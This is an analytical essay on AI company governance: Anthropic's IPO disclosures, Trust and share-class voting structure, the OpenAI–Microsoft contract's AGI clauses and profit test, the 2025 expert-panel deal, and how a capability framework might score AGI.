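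Nolan considers these perhaps the wildest risk disclosures from any company preparing to go public. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic played the danger down by mentioning existential risk only briefly, mostly treating alignment as an ordinary engineering problem, and understating how much it would pay for safety. Both can be right, since the warnings are extreme for a prospectus but mild for a company whose chief executive puts the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. The warnings are also weak evidence of what Anthropic will do. Lawyers tend to include everything because a company that omits a serious risk may be sued if the harm occurs, and disclosing a risk does not commit the company to reducing it.

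In the first amendment, on 2 November, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" its Responsible Scaling Policy's definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI", according to Rijo. Meeting the definition would trigger extra safety requirements. In a further amendment on 10 November, the company reported that it had met the definition, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones.

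This is the closest thing Anthropic has to an AGI trigger, with an event (AI speeding up AI research), a definition, and a consequence. Anthropic decides whether it has met the definition, and it can also rewrite the policy, which is voluntary. Its incentives are mixed, because meeting the definition means more precautions, which cost money, but also gives investors evidence that the plan to build better AI with AI is working.

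### The Long-Term Benefit Trust and the founders' votes

Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic has no nonprofit parent. It set up the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, and gave it the right to elect directors. The Trust's power became clearer, and in some ways weaker, as the company prepared to sell shares.

*Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, explains that in early October 2026 the Trust could fill four of the board's seven seats. Holders of common stock had elected Dario and Daniela Amodei, and holders of preferred stock had elected a third director. But the trustees had not filled one of the Trust's seats, which had been empty since May, so the Trust did not have an actual majority. The board had three directors from the Trust and three from the stockholders, and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, normally had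 the deciding vote in a tie.

Anthropic must also notify the Trust before taking certain steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. The Trust could then try to stop the transfer through the directors it had elected. This rule, too, depends on how capable a system is, which gives the Trust a reason to follow the technology closely.

It is less clear whether stockholders can override the trustees. Anthropic has described "failsafe" provisions under which a large enough supermajority can change the Trust without its consent. AI Lab Watch's *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* reports that an earlier certificate gave the necessary voting thresholds. The post by loops found no way to override the Trust in the September 2026 certificate, and inferred that any such mechanism must be in the trust agreement. That agreement was still unpublished, so outsiders could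 not tell how easily investors might remove the Trust.

For the share sale, Anthropic created a structure with five classes of common stock:

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Financial interest in the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, the co-founders and others | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of the total | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Only on certain limited matters | No |
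| F | A company that seven co-founders own (one share) | 50.1% on most matters, including the election of directors whom the Trust does not choose | No |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires them | Yes |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Elects a majority of the board | No |

If every public investor voted for a proposal and the founders voted their single Class F share against it, the proposal would fail by 49.9% to 50.1%. Anthropic therefore warned buyers of Class A stock that they generally could not affect the outcome of any vote. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) explains two exceptions. If a majority of the founders cannot agree, their share is voted in proportion to the public's votes, and the share disappears if fewer than three of the seven founders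 remain at the company for 90 days. *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic* (Dina, 2026) reports that the founders can name ranked successors confidentially, so investors do not know who might replace a founder in these votes.

Anthropic's seven founders each own about 240 million Class A shares, which together make up roughly a tenth of the company. They have pledged to give away 80% of their holdings, and could give away up to 98% without losing their voting power. If all seven gave away 98%, they would control most stockholder votes while owning about 0.2% of the company's value. This should reduce the influence of profit on their decisions, but it would also leave them with little to lose financially from a bad one.

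On these terms, removing the public benefit from the certificate would require approval from a board on which the Trust has chosen most of the members, and then the founders' votes. Investors could not force the change, and neither the founders nor the Trust could make it alone. Mowshowitz found an important exception, which is that the founders and employees can together overrule the Trust. Many employees own stock, so this group has more at stake in the share price than the trustees do.

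Mowshowitz also thinks the Trust looks like a body for good governance rather than AI safety. Lichtenberg's list of trustees partly supports this view. The four are Neil Shah, who runs a global health charity; Richard Fontaine, the head of a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and the physicist Christopher Stubbs. A fifth seat is empty. All four have experience of serious institutions, but none made a career in AI safety, which Anthropic names first among the kinds of expertise trustees are supposed to have.

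### The public benefit after the share sale

The sale went ahead on 18 November 2026 at $83 a share, which valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion, according to AP's *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026). Trading began the next day. Anthropic (2026) reported that investors had bought about $93.5 billion of Class A stock by the close of the offering on 20 November, including about $2 billion from existing holders. Seven technology companies, among them Google, Nvidia and Microsoft, bought another $26 billion of Class N stock. Microsoft's new Anthropic shares carry no ordinary votes, whereas its investment in OpenAI enabled it to block a merger there.

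Nobody has a measure of responsible AI development as exact as the profits that public companies report every quarter. Experts told the Associated Press, in a story carried by ABC News, that Anthropic had wide leeway in assessing its own benefit to society. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, worried that people in Silicon Valley live in echo chambers where they sincerely believe their work is good for humanity. A company run by such people could meet its own standard every year without learning much about its effects.

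Outsiders can check some of Anthropic's promises. It put 846.8 million Class N shares, about 5% of the company, into a Public Benefit Fund. They were worth about $70 billion at the offering price. In the third quarter of 2026 it also recorded $2 billion in charges for a donation-matching programme. Without those charges, it would have had an operating profit instead of a $567 million loss. However, a company could give away this much money and still fail to develop AI responsibly.

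Kreps expects the real test to come when the public benefit becomes costly. For example, she said competition from Chinese models that will answer almost any question might tempt Anthropic to loosen its safeguards. In *Anthropic’s Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure*, Frazier (2026) discussed with Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School what would make a commitment to safety last when it conflicts sharply with profit.

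Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, used Elon Musk's offer for Twitter to show how PBC status could matter. Musk offered far more than Twitter's advisers thought it was worth, so the directors of an ordinary company would have breached their duties by refusing, even if they distrusted him. The directors of a PBC could also have considered the public interest. At Anthropic, this protection is largely redundant as long as the Class F share exists, because the founders can vote down a takeover for any reason.

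Google also made a promise in its 2004 prospectus, "Don't Be Evil", but it had no legal force, and critics accuse Google of abandoning it. Anthropic's purpose is in its certificate of incorporation, so its directors have a legal duty to weigh it, and the listing has made that duty easier to enforce. Stockholders can now sue over how the directors balance that purpose against other interests if they together hold $2 million of stock, or about 24,100 shares at the offering price, instead of 2% of the company. Winning would still be hard, because informed people will disagree about what "responsibly" means.

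## 2023 to mid-2025: AGI as a board decision and as $100 billion in profit

Microsoft invested another $10 billion in OpenAI in January 2023, two months after the launch of ChatGPT, and the companies revised their contract. Under the 2019 version, Microsoft could license only "pre-AGI" technology, and OpenAI's board decided when AGI had arrived. The board kept that power in 2023. The revised contract contained a second test, "sufficient AGI", which depended on how much profit a system could generate. Microsoft could not pursue AGI itself.

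The contract was not public. The Information, a technology news site, reported the profit test in December 2024, based on documents OpenAI had given its investors. In June and July 2025 Wired, relying largely on unnamed people who knew the terms, reported the name "sufficient AGI", the rule for disagreements and the ban on Microsoft's own AGI work. Musk's lawsuit then produced firmer evidence about the money. The 2019 contract became a trial exhibit, and in May 2026 Satya Nadella testified about the returns Microsoft expected under the 2023 deal.

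In October 2025, Microsoft attached a blog post about the next version of the deal to an SEC report (Microsoft, 2025). The post indirectly confirms the ban, but Microsoft stated that the attachment did not count as "filed" under the section of US securities law that makes companies liable for misleading filings. The financial terms of 2023 are fairly well established, but the procedure for declaring AGI is known mainly from Wired's sources.

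| | Declaration by the board | Sufficient AGI | Ban on Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event | OpenAI builds AGI | OpenAI builds a system that could repay its early investors in full | Microsoft pursues AGI itself |
| Test | The Charter's definition | The ability to generate about $100 billion in profit | None known |
| Who decides | OpenAI's board alone | OpenAI, with Microsoft's agreement, which Microsoft could not unreasonably refuse | Nobody in particular |
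| Consequence | Microsoft has no rights to the AGI | Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's new technology end | Microsoft is in breach of contract |
| Disputes | Probably a court | Probably a court, which would ask whether Microsoft's refusal was reasonable | Probably a court |

### A declaration by the board

OpenAI's board could decide, without asking Microsoft, that a system was AGI under the Charter's definition, meaning that it outperformed people at most economically valuable work. Microsoft would then have no right to commercialise that system (Jamaica Gleaner, 2025), though it would keep its rights to earlier models. The Daily Star's *OpenAI's AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* reports that OpenAI had insisted on such a limit when it accepted Microsoft's first $1 billion.

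Microsoft had no known right of appeal, but it could have sued for breach of contract. The outcome would then have depended largely on whether the contract ended Microsoft's rights when OpenAI built AGI or when the board determined that it had. In the first case, a judge would have had to decide whether the system outperformed people at most work. In the second, the judge might have asked only whether the directors had decided honestly and on reasonable evidence, which would have been much easier for OpenAI to prove.

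Such a test is only as independent as the board, and Microsoft gained influence over the board in November 2023. The directors fired Altman that month, and Microsoft offered jobs to him, Brockman and anyone who wanted to follow them. It estimated that hiring the whole team would cost about $25 billion, according to GeekWire. Helen Toner testified that the offer made the employees' threats to leave more credible and strengthened Altman's demand to return (Luciano-Adams, 2026, *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI*). Altman was back within days, and most of the directors who had fired him left.

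Nadella also had a say in who replaced them, so Microsoft, which had the most to lose from a declaration of AGI, helped screen the people who would decide whether to declare it. He objected to two candidates, Diane Greene and Bing Gordon, because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors in AI, and suggested Sue Desmond-Hellmann, who joined the board later. He testified that he had proposed mostly business leaders because he "didn't think the challenge was safety". OpenAI's insiders had asked for his views, and the old board, which formally appointed the new one, could have ignored them.

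The episode also showed the directors that their formal powers had little effect if the staff and Microsoft both opposed them. They clearly had the right to dismiss the chief executive, but had to reinstate him within a week. A contested declaration of AGI would have been harder to defend.

### Sufficient AGI

According to The Information, as quoted by Willison, the second test was that OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when it had developed "systems that have the ability to generate the maximum total profits" owed to its earliest investors, including Microsoft. That maximum was about $100 billion.

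According to Wired, Microsoft had to agree that a system had passed, but could not unreasonably dispute this. It could presumably have objected that OpenAI's forecast left out the cost of new data centres, but not merely because it would lose a valuable licence.

Accounts differ on whether a system had to meet both tests. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes the profit requirement as an addition to the Charter's definition, so both applied. The Information's use of the word "only" suggests the same. Wired's reporting treats the tests as separate, and a declaration by the board would by itself have denied Microsoft access to the AGI.

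Suppose OpenAI builds a system that can do most human work, but rivals build equally good ones and competition drives the price down to the cost of running them. The system would meet the Charter's definition of AGI but could never earn $100 billion in profit. Microsoft would keep its licence if the system had to pass both tests, but would immediately lose its rights to the system if the board's declaration was enough.

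Some evidence suggests that Microsoft's rights did extend to AGI. Steven Molo, Musk's lead trial lawyer, told the court that the 2023 agreement had expanded Microsoft's access to include it, and one of The Information's sources said that Microsoft would get any technology OpenAI developed by 2030, whether or not it was AGI. But Molo had a reason to make the deal look generous to Microsoft. Altman also told Congress in May 2023 that the nonprofit would govern AGI, and OpenAI stated on its website that Microsoft's licences excluded it. The accounts are compatible if Microsoft had rights to AGI only until the system became "sufficient". In that case, OpenAI's public statements left out an important exception.

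### Where the $100 billion comes from

OpenAI capped its investors' returns at the time, and the $100 billion threshold equalled the maximum that its earliest investors could receive. The second test therefore depended on whether a system could generate enough profit to pay those investors in full, not on its intelligence.

The trial made it possible to check the arithmetic. Ithildin's *Musk v Altman 4:24-cv-04722*, an unsigned digest of the court filings, breaks down Microsoft's $92 billion target by round and adds a figure for the company through which employees held their stakes. The total comes from David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School who testified for Musk.

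| Who was owed the money | Contribution | Maximum return | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, 2019 | $1 billion | $20 billion | 20 |
| Microsoft, 2021 | $2 billion | $12 billion | 6 |
| Microsoft, 2023 | $10 billion | $60 billion | 6 |
| Employees' company | Not given | $150 billion | Not given |
| OpenAI's nonprofit | Technology valued at $60.8 million | $6.08 billion | 100 |
| Everyone else | Not given | About $27 billion | Not given |
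| **Total** | | **$275 billion** | |

The figure for "everyone else" is the $275 billion minus the other rows, assuming that the employees' $150 billion was part of the total.

No row or total in the table is exactly $100 billion. The closest match is about $105 billion, the sum of Microsoft's $92 billion and the maximum returns of the first outside investors. Those named earlier, such as Khosla Ventures and the University of Michigan, put in $133 million and could receive 100 times that, or $13.3 billion. This fits The Information's phrase about the earliest investors, but it is an inference.

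If the $100 billion figure is right, the threshold was far below the $275 billion needed to pay all the holders. The nonprofit would have begun to collect the excess profits only after the other holders had received their shares of that sum. A system able to generate $100 billion could therefore have ended Microsoft's licence long before the nonprofit received its main financial reward. The nonprofit's own maximum share of the $275 billion was about 2.2%, and Microsoft's was 15 times as large. Schizer asked whether Microsoft's contribution was that much more important.

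Accounts differ on how fast Microsoft's maximum would have grown. If the 20% annual increase applied to the whole $92 billion, as Luciano-Adams reports, the total would be about $191 billion after four increases, before an adjustment for inflation. Ithildin applies the increase only to the $60 billion from 2023, which would make the total about $156 billion. It is unclear whether the AGI threshold would have risen too. If it did, AGI became harder to reach under the contract each year.

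### The ability to earn

Some readers thought OpenAI had to earn $100 billion before it could declare AGI. Thurrott's *Microsoft, OpenAI Tied AGI Metric to Profits, Not Intelligence* assumed that the figure meant annual profits and concluded that the partnership would last "basically forever", because OpenAI had never made a profit and was on track for only about $4 billion in revenue in 2024. The Decoder also expected OpenAI to take many years to reach the threshold, since the company forecast that its first annual profit would come in 2029.

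Under the test The Information reported, a system had to be capable of generating $100 billion in profit. OpenAI did not need to have earned that money, so it could in principle have passed with a convincing forecast for a system it had not yet sold.

Suppose that in 2026 OpenAI finishes a system that it expects to bring in $10 billion of profit a year for ten years. The forecast totals $100 billion, so the system passes immediately, whereas it would not pass a test based on profits already earned until 2036. But future profit is worth less than profit today. If the companies discount each year's profit by 10% a year, a common method in finance, the forecast is worth about $61 billion and the system fails. They would also have to agree on how long customers will want the system, what rivals will charge and whether to subtract the cost of training it.

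These questions make the ban on unreasonable objections weaker than it looks. Honest forecasts for a new technology can differ by a factor of ten, so Microsoft would usually have had a reasonable basis for disagreeing. Its position would have weakened once early sales results supported OpenAI's forecast. The second test therefore probably gave Microsoft something close to a veto at first, but less protection as actual profits accumulated.

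However, there is a good reason to test a system's ability to earn profits rather than its actual earnings. If OpenAI had needed to earn the money first, it would have had to sell a possibly dangerous system to prove that the system was AGI. By then Microsoft would have been selling it too. Under a test of ability, OpenAI could hold the system back for safety and still argue that the system had passed.

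### The ban on Microsoft's own AGI

The best evidence for the ban is the October 2025 announcement ending it, in which OpenAI wrote that Microsoft "can now independently pursue AGI alone or in partnership with third parties". The "now" implies that Microsoft previously could not. The announcement has a separate term for AGI that Microsoft builds with OpenAI's intellectual property, so the ban probably also covered work that used none of it.

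A ban like this is hard to apply without a test for what counts as working towards AGI. A company would probably build AGI in steps, so a bigger language model for Microsoft's office software might also be progress towards it. A court could look at Microsoft's stated aims, the computing power it used or the abilities of the finished system, and might reach a different answer with each. OpenAI's ability to enforce the ban also depended on what it knew about Microsoft's internal research.

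OpenAI had an ordinary commercial reason to want the ban. Without it, Microsoft might have used its licensed access to OpenAI's technology to build a rival. Microsoft also had the right to place 20 of its engineers inside OpenAI over the first three years, and Nadella acknowledged that one in ten engineers there would then be Microsoft employees. The ban also removed one competitor from a race that OpenAI's Charter describes as dangerous, but it left more power with OpenAI, which the Charter also warns against.

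The ban made the rest of the clause riskier for Microsoft. Nadella had written in April 2022 that he did not want Microsoft to become IBM while OpenAI became the next Microsoft. Microsoft had been IBM's software supplier in the 1980s and outgrew its much larger partner. He testified that Microsoft could not afford to build one supercomputer for OpenAI and another for itself, so it was "taking a massive dependency on OpenAI", GeekWire reports. If OpenAI's board declared AGI, Microsoft would lose access to the best system and have no comparable one of its own, because it had agreed not to try to build one. Even if the ban ended that day, Microsoft would start years behind.

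It is unclear how the ban would have applied if OpenAI had collapsed in November 2023. Microsoft had prepared a new subsidiary for Altman's team, whose members had joined OpenAI to build AGI and would presumably have wanted to continue. With almost no staff left, OpenAI might have had little means of stopping them except the contract.

### When each side would want AGI to arrive

OpenAI had an obvious reason to declare AGI early. Every new model it built went to Microsoft under the licence, and Microsoft sold products based on those models that competed with OpenAI's own. A declaration would have let OpenAI keep its most valuable system to itself or offer it through other cloud companies. Siegler writes in *Microsoft Claws Away 'The Clause' as OpenAI Claws Back Some Independence* that the clause therefore gave OpenAI a "position of power" over Microsoft.

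OpenAI also had strong reasons to delay declaring AGI, besides its dependence on Microsoft's computers. Microsoft would almost certainly have sued. If a court had found that the system was not AGI, OpenAI would have damaged its main partnership for nothing and made any later declaration less believable. A declaration would also have prompted regulators and the public to ask what OpenAI was doing to make sure that AGI benefited everyone.

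The threat of declaring AGI was therefore more useful to OpenAI than a declaration, because carrying it out and getting a court ruling would end the uncertainty that made the threat valuable. Even an implausible claim to AGI could affect the negotiations. To use invented figures, suppose that access to OpenAI's future models is worth $50 billion to Microsoft and that a declaration has a one-in-five chance of surviving in court. Microsoft should then be willing to make concessions worth up to $10 billion to remove the risk, even if it is confident of winning.

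Microsoft's interests were mixed. As an investor, it wanted OpenAI to build something extremely profitable, but as a licensee it wanted AGI to come as late as possible, preferably after 2030, when its access was due to end anyway. If AGI had come sooner, Microsoft would have lost the licence but presumably kept its claim to $92 billion. A forecast of $100 billion in profit would still have been poor compensation for losing the technology immediately, since the forecast might be wrong.

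One of Wired's sources said that Microsoft did not believe OpenAI would reach AGI by 2030. Microsoft still wanted to keep its access if OpenAI did. A company sure that AGI is far away has little reason to bargain hard over what happens when it arrives, so Microsoft may have been less worried about AGI than about OpenAI's board declaring it anyway.

The employees' company could receive up to $150 billion of OpenAI's profits, more than Microsoft could, so employees gained from whatever made OpenAI more valuable. That could be declaring AGI early, which would free the best models from Microsoft's licence, or declaring it late, which would keep Microsoft supplying money and computers. The directors could hardly have ignored employees' preference after November 2023, when most of the staff threatened to quit over Sam Altman's firing.

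By 2025 OpenAI needed Microsoft's consent to become a public benefit corporation, and Microsoft wanted to remove the risk that an AGI declaration would end its access to OpenAI's technology. OpenAI could offer to weaken the AGI clause in exchange for that consent, which gave it another reason not to invoke the clause first.

### The unpublished paper on five levels

An unpublished OpenAI research paper, *Five Levels of General AI Capabilities*, became part of the dispute. Wired reported on the paper in June 2025 and said it had seen a draft dated September 2024. The paper placed AI systems on a scale instead of drawing a single line between AGI and everything below it.

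OpenAI had shown employees a five-level scale in July 2024, according to press reports that month:

1. Chatbots that can hold a conversation.
2. "Reasoners" that solve basic problems as well as a person with a doctorate.
3. Agents that can act for a user over several days.
4. Innovators that help to make new inventions.
5. Systems that can do the work of an entire organisation.

OpenAI told its staff that it was at the first level and close to the second. A scale like this suits research, because different abilities improve at different speeds. It suits a contract less well, because Microsoft's rights had to end at a specific point, and a reasonable person could put AGI at the third, fourth or fifth level.

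Wired's sources said that the paper could have made it harder for OpenAI to declare AGI. If OpenAI had published the scale in late 2024 with its best model near the second level, and its board had declared AGI a few months later, Microsoft's lawyers would have asked which levels the model had passed in between. OpenAI's own researchers would have written the standard for answering them. The board had more room to interpret the Charter's definition of AGI as long as nothing more specific was public.

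Publication could also have helped OpenAI. If it had named one level as AGI well in advance, a later declaration would have looked less like a bargaining tactic. But OpenAI would then have found it hard to declare AGI before reaching that level.

Some of the sources said that people at OpenAI had cited the Microsoft partnership as a reason to hold the paper back. OpenAI denied withholding these ideas to protect the partnership, and a spokesperson called the five levels an early attempt at terminology, not a scientific research paper. Companies abandon drafts for many reasons, so the sources may have overstated this one. Either way, the agreement with Microsoft gave OpenAI a financial reason to be vague about how close AGI was, even though OpenAI had promised in its Charter to help society prepare for AGI.

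### Whether a profit test makes sense

The profit test drew much mockery. Eschaton's *AGI Is When We Get Rich* (2024) joked that the definition "makes perfect sense to the suits", who would consider any other definition insane. Thurrott called the test "patently ludicrous" and argued that AGI is a technical term, so people should be able to prove or disprove a claim that a system is AGI by using it.

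The joke contains the serious objection that profit is an unreliable measure of general intelligence. Alphabet made about $100 billion in profit in 2024, mostly from advertising, without having built AGI. A company with a popular product, loyal customers and weak competitors could pass a test based only on profit with quite limited software. If systems also had to meet the Charter's definition, as The Decoder's account suggests, such software would not have qualified, but the profit test could still have excluded systems that met the definition but earned too little.

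Willison, who also found the result odd, gives the usual defence that a contract that depends on when AGI arrives needs "something a little more concrete" than the Charter's definition. He is right, and people who call AGI a technical term tend to overlook that researchers have never agreed on a technical test for it. In 2023 a judge could not have used any benchmark to determine whether a system outperformed people at most economically valuable work.

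The defence of the financial test would be stronger if OpenAI had needed to earn the profits. Auditors cannot check what a new system will earn over its lifetime the way they can check a company's past earnings. By basing the test on a system's ability to earn the profits, the companies gave up much of the precision that was supposed to justify it. They replaced an argument about what counts as work with one about prices, costs and competitors, which lawyers and accountants at least know how to conduct.

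The test makes more sense as a condition of repayment than as a definition of AGI. Microsoft was investing billions of dollars and restricting its own research, so it could fairly ask to keep its access until OpenAI's technology could repay the investment. Many partnerships contain similar terms, and few people would have laughed at this one if the companies had not called the threshold AGI.

Whether a system was called AGI mattered because OpenAI had promised that its nonprofit would control AGI, and had told investors in 2019 that its duty to the mission came before their returns. If a system had to pass both the board's test and the profit test, Microsoft could have kept using AGI as the Charter defines it until that AGI was valuable enough to pay the early investors everything they were owed.

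## October 2025 to April 2026: an expert panel, then payments without an AGI condition

OpenAI and Microsoft renegotiated the AGI clause in the autumn of 2025, as part of the deal that let OpenAI become a public benefit corporation. In September they signed a non-binding memorandum, which Microsoft (2025) announced without giving any terms. They announced the binding agreement on 28 October.

### The agreement of 28 October 2025

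The contract is not public, but OpenAI published a list of its main terms. Several concern the application programming interface (API) through which other companies' software uses OpenAI's models.

| Right or duty | How long it would last | What AGI would change |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models and products | Through 2032 | Nothing: the licence includes models built after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails" |
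| Microsoft's exclusive rights to that technology, and Azure's exclusive right to host the API | Until AGI | Exclusivity ends |
| Microsoft's access to research IP | Until the expert panel verifies AGI or through 2030, whichever comes first | Access ends when the panel verifies AGI |
| OpenAI's revenue share payments to Microsoft | Until the expert panel verifies AGI | The arrangement ends when the panel verifies AGI |
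| Microsoft's freedom to pursue AGI, alone or with others | No end date given | Nothing |
| Compute thresholds for any AGI that Microsoft develops with OpenAI's IP | Until someone declares AGI | The thresholds no longer apply |
| OpenAI's purchase of another $250 billion of Azure services | No period given | Nothing |

The biggest change was to the licence, which OpenAI had described since 2019 as covering only pre-AGI technology. Microsoft could now use and sell OpenAI's models through 2032 whether or not they were AGI, subject to "appropriate safety guardrails". OpenAI did not explain what these guardrails were or who would judge them. The AGI clause was originally meant to keep AGI out of a commercial licence. It therefore stopped serving that purpose in October 2025, six months before commentators said the clause was over.

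AGI still mattered for research IP, which OpenAI defined as the confidential methods used to develop its models and systems. This excluded a model's architecture, its weights (the numbers it learns in training), the code for running and fine-tuning it, and data centre technology, and Microsoft kept its rights to all of those. If the panel had verified AGI in 2028, Microsoft could have kept running OpenAI's finished models for four more years, but it would have lost the right to learn how OpenAI trained them.

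The boundary is harder to draw for a model that OpenAI uses only internally. Research IP includes models intended only for internal use or research, but it excludes model weights, and a model cannot be used without its weights. If OpenAI had built an AGI and used it only to design better AI, Microsoft might have lost all access to it on the day the panel verified it, despite having a licence to models built after AGI. AI research may be the most valuable use of an AGI, so the licence was probably worth somewhat less than it first appears.

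The compute thresholds are the only part of the agreement that relies on a simple physical quantity, the number of arithmetic operations used in training. For example, 100,000 chips that each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second perform about 9 × 10²⁶ in 100 days. An auditor could check such a figure from a data centre's records without a theory of intelligence. However, OpenAI gave no numbers and said only that the thresholds were "significantly larger" than the systems used to train the leading models of the time. It also did not say whether Microsoft had to stay below them or could exceed them on certain conditions. Computing power is also only a rough guide to ability, because better methods let developers train a stronger model with fewer operations.

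### What each side gained

The October agreement left Microsoft with a stake of about 27% in OpenAI, worth roughly $135 billion. Without OpenAI's recent funding rounds, the stake would have been 32.5%. Microsoft also got a large new order for its cloud business and seven years of access to OpenAI's models. It could now start work on AGI, with partners of its choice, without breaching its contract. *OpenAI has an AGI problem*, a news article on the deal, notes that these partners could include OpenAI's competitors, and that Microsoft had begun buying AI from Anthropic the month before.

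OpenAI got the consent it needed to restructure, along with several commercial freedoms. Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal on OpenAI's computing, so OpenAI could buy from other cloud companies without offering Microsoft the business first. OpenAI could develop products with other companies, although API products had to run on Azure. It could sell API access to US national security agencies on any cloud, and let anyone download models that met certain capability criteria. Microsoft also lost any claim to OpenAI's consumer hardware.

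Microsoft gained more than OpenAI from the terms on AGI. OpenAI now needed an outside expert panel to approve any declaration of AGI. After an approved declaration, Microsoft would have lost its exclusivity, its rights to research methods and its income from OpenAI, but kept its rights to the models.

OpenAI still had a strong reason to declare AGI. If, to use invented figures, it had revenue of $50 billion a year and paid Microsoft a fifth of it, verification would save it $10 billion a year. OpenAI gave no other end date for the revenue share, so it might have had to pay indefinitely if the panel never verified AGI. It also said that payments would be "made over a longer period of time", which suggests that the companies had postponed some of them, but it did not say whether it would still owe the postponed sums after verification.

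### The expert panel

OpenAI devoted one sentence of the October announcement to the panel, saying that an "independent expert panel" would verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Neither OpenAI nor Microsoft has published the names or number of the panel's members, who would appoint and pay them, what standard they would apply, what evidence they could demand, or whether the losing side could appeal. The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI* criticized the lack of names and criteria, and noted that in a joint podcast Altman and Nadella had no shared definition of AGI or timeline for it.

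Altman had called AGI "not a super useful term" in August 2025, and in February Nadella had objected to the idea of Microsoft and others attributing "some AGI milestone to ourselves". The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless* describes it as ironic that they then tied billions of dollars to the term. This criticism is a little unfair, since contracts often rely on terms nobody likes and can define them as precisely as the parties need. But it is harder to dismiss because the companies have not published their definition.

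Even without the details, a panel improved on the earlier arrangements, because outside experts would not gain or lose a licence by their vote.

The panel's independence would have depended on how the companies chose its members. In commercial arbitration, each side often names one member, and those two choose a third, who tends to hold the deciding vote. A neutral third member would have been hard to find because most people who know enough about frontier AI to judge a claim of AGI have worked for one of the leading companies, own shares in one, or compete with them.

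The panel also could have reviewed an AGI claim only after OpenAI declared AGI, so it protected against a premature declaration but not a late one. If OpenAI had built AGI without declaring it, Microsoft could not have asked the panel for a review. It would also have had little reason to, since it kept its income and exclusive rights in the meantime. The public might have had more reason to want an answer, but it was not a party to the agreement.

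If the panel had rejected a declaration of AGI, OpenAI might have been free to declare it again a month later with a slightly better model, unless the contract set a waiting period. Courts usually overturn an agreed expert's findings only on narrow grounds, such as fraud or going beyond the question asked. Unless the contract provided for an appeal, one mistaken verdict could therefore have moved billions of dollars with no practical way to reverse it.

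### What a panel could have measured

A panel applying the Charter's definition would have had to compare an AI system with people across most of the economy, which could take years. A test of cognitive abilities would have been much quicker. If the contract still used the 2023 test of "sufficient AGI", the panel would have needed expertise in accounting more than in AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues published the most detailed test of this kind in the same month as the agreement. A system can earn up to ten points for each of ten abilities. Nothing public suggests that OpenAI or Microsoft considered using the test, but it gives an idea of how far a panel could have got in judging whether a system was AGI.

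| Ability | What it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, social science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | From recognising letters to writing well | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic, algebra, geometry, probability, calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Solving unfamiliar problems, planning, inferring what others think | 0 | 7 |
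| Working memory | Holding and changing information in mind | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Learning and keeping new information | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling facts fluently without making them up | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Understanding and creating images and video | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm and music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Doing simple tasks quickly | 3 | 3 |
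| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

Each ability divides into smaller tests, many of them similar to tests psychologists give people. General knowledge covers five subjects worth two points each, with questions such as what shape a sulphur tetrafluoride molecule has. Speed has ten tests worth one point each. In one, the system has 20 seconds to draw as many circles as it can with a mouse. Both models scored three points for speed by reading, writing and calculating quickly, and got nothing on the other tests.

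GPT-5 scored 30 points higher than GPT-4, and the whole gain came from seven of the ten abilities. The other three, speed and the two kinds of long-term memory, did not improve in two years. Developers partly compensate for poor memory by giving a model a very long text to work from or letting it search the internet. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and argue that they create a brittle illusion of generality. Long texts take a lot of computation to process, and relying on them does not scale to jobs that require weeks of accumulated experience.

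A panel would have had to decide whether to allow these workarounds. Microsoft sells complete products, and its customers don't care whether an assistant remembers a client's preferences or looks them up each time. But if the panel tested products with all their tools, OpenAI might have been able to raise its score by adding a better search engine to an unchanged model.

*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) points out another difficulty: the total is an arithmetic mean, so strength in one ability makes up for weakness in another. A system with full marks in nine abilities and none in memory storage would score 90. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves warn that such a system would have a kind of amnesia, and recommend publishing the full profile alongside the total. In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Reynolds (2025) considers the framework a major improvement on single benchmarks but asks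 whether a system that retains nothing between sessions can be generally intelligent.

A geometric mean would penalize the gap more heavily. It multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, so a single zero makes the result zero. GPT-5 would then have scored zero, the same as GPT-4, despite its progress. The choice between the two formulas is partly a matter of taste, which is acceptable in a research paper, but in a contract that choice could determine who owns what.

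Setting the pass mark at 100, as Hendrycks and colleagues do, removes the problem because a system then has to succeed at everything, but it also makes each small test decisive. A system that failed only at drawing circles would score 99, and OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft. The standard is also higher than "well-educated" suggests. A score of 100 requires mastering every ability on the list, so many university graduates would presumably fall short.

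The framework also has no automatic test. It is a large collection of tasks with examples, and assessors mark the results by hand, using the best tests available at the time. Hendrycks and colleagues expect different people to produce different scores and leave readers to judge which are reasonable. They chose this approach partly because fixed sets of questions eventually leak, and companies sometimes train models on questions very similar to those in a known test. An assessor can respond by rephrasing the questions. But flexible marking would have given the lawyers on each side many grounds to dispute a score.

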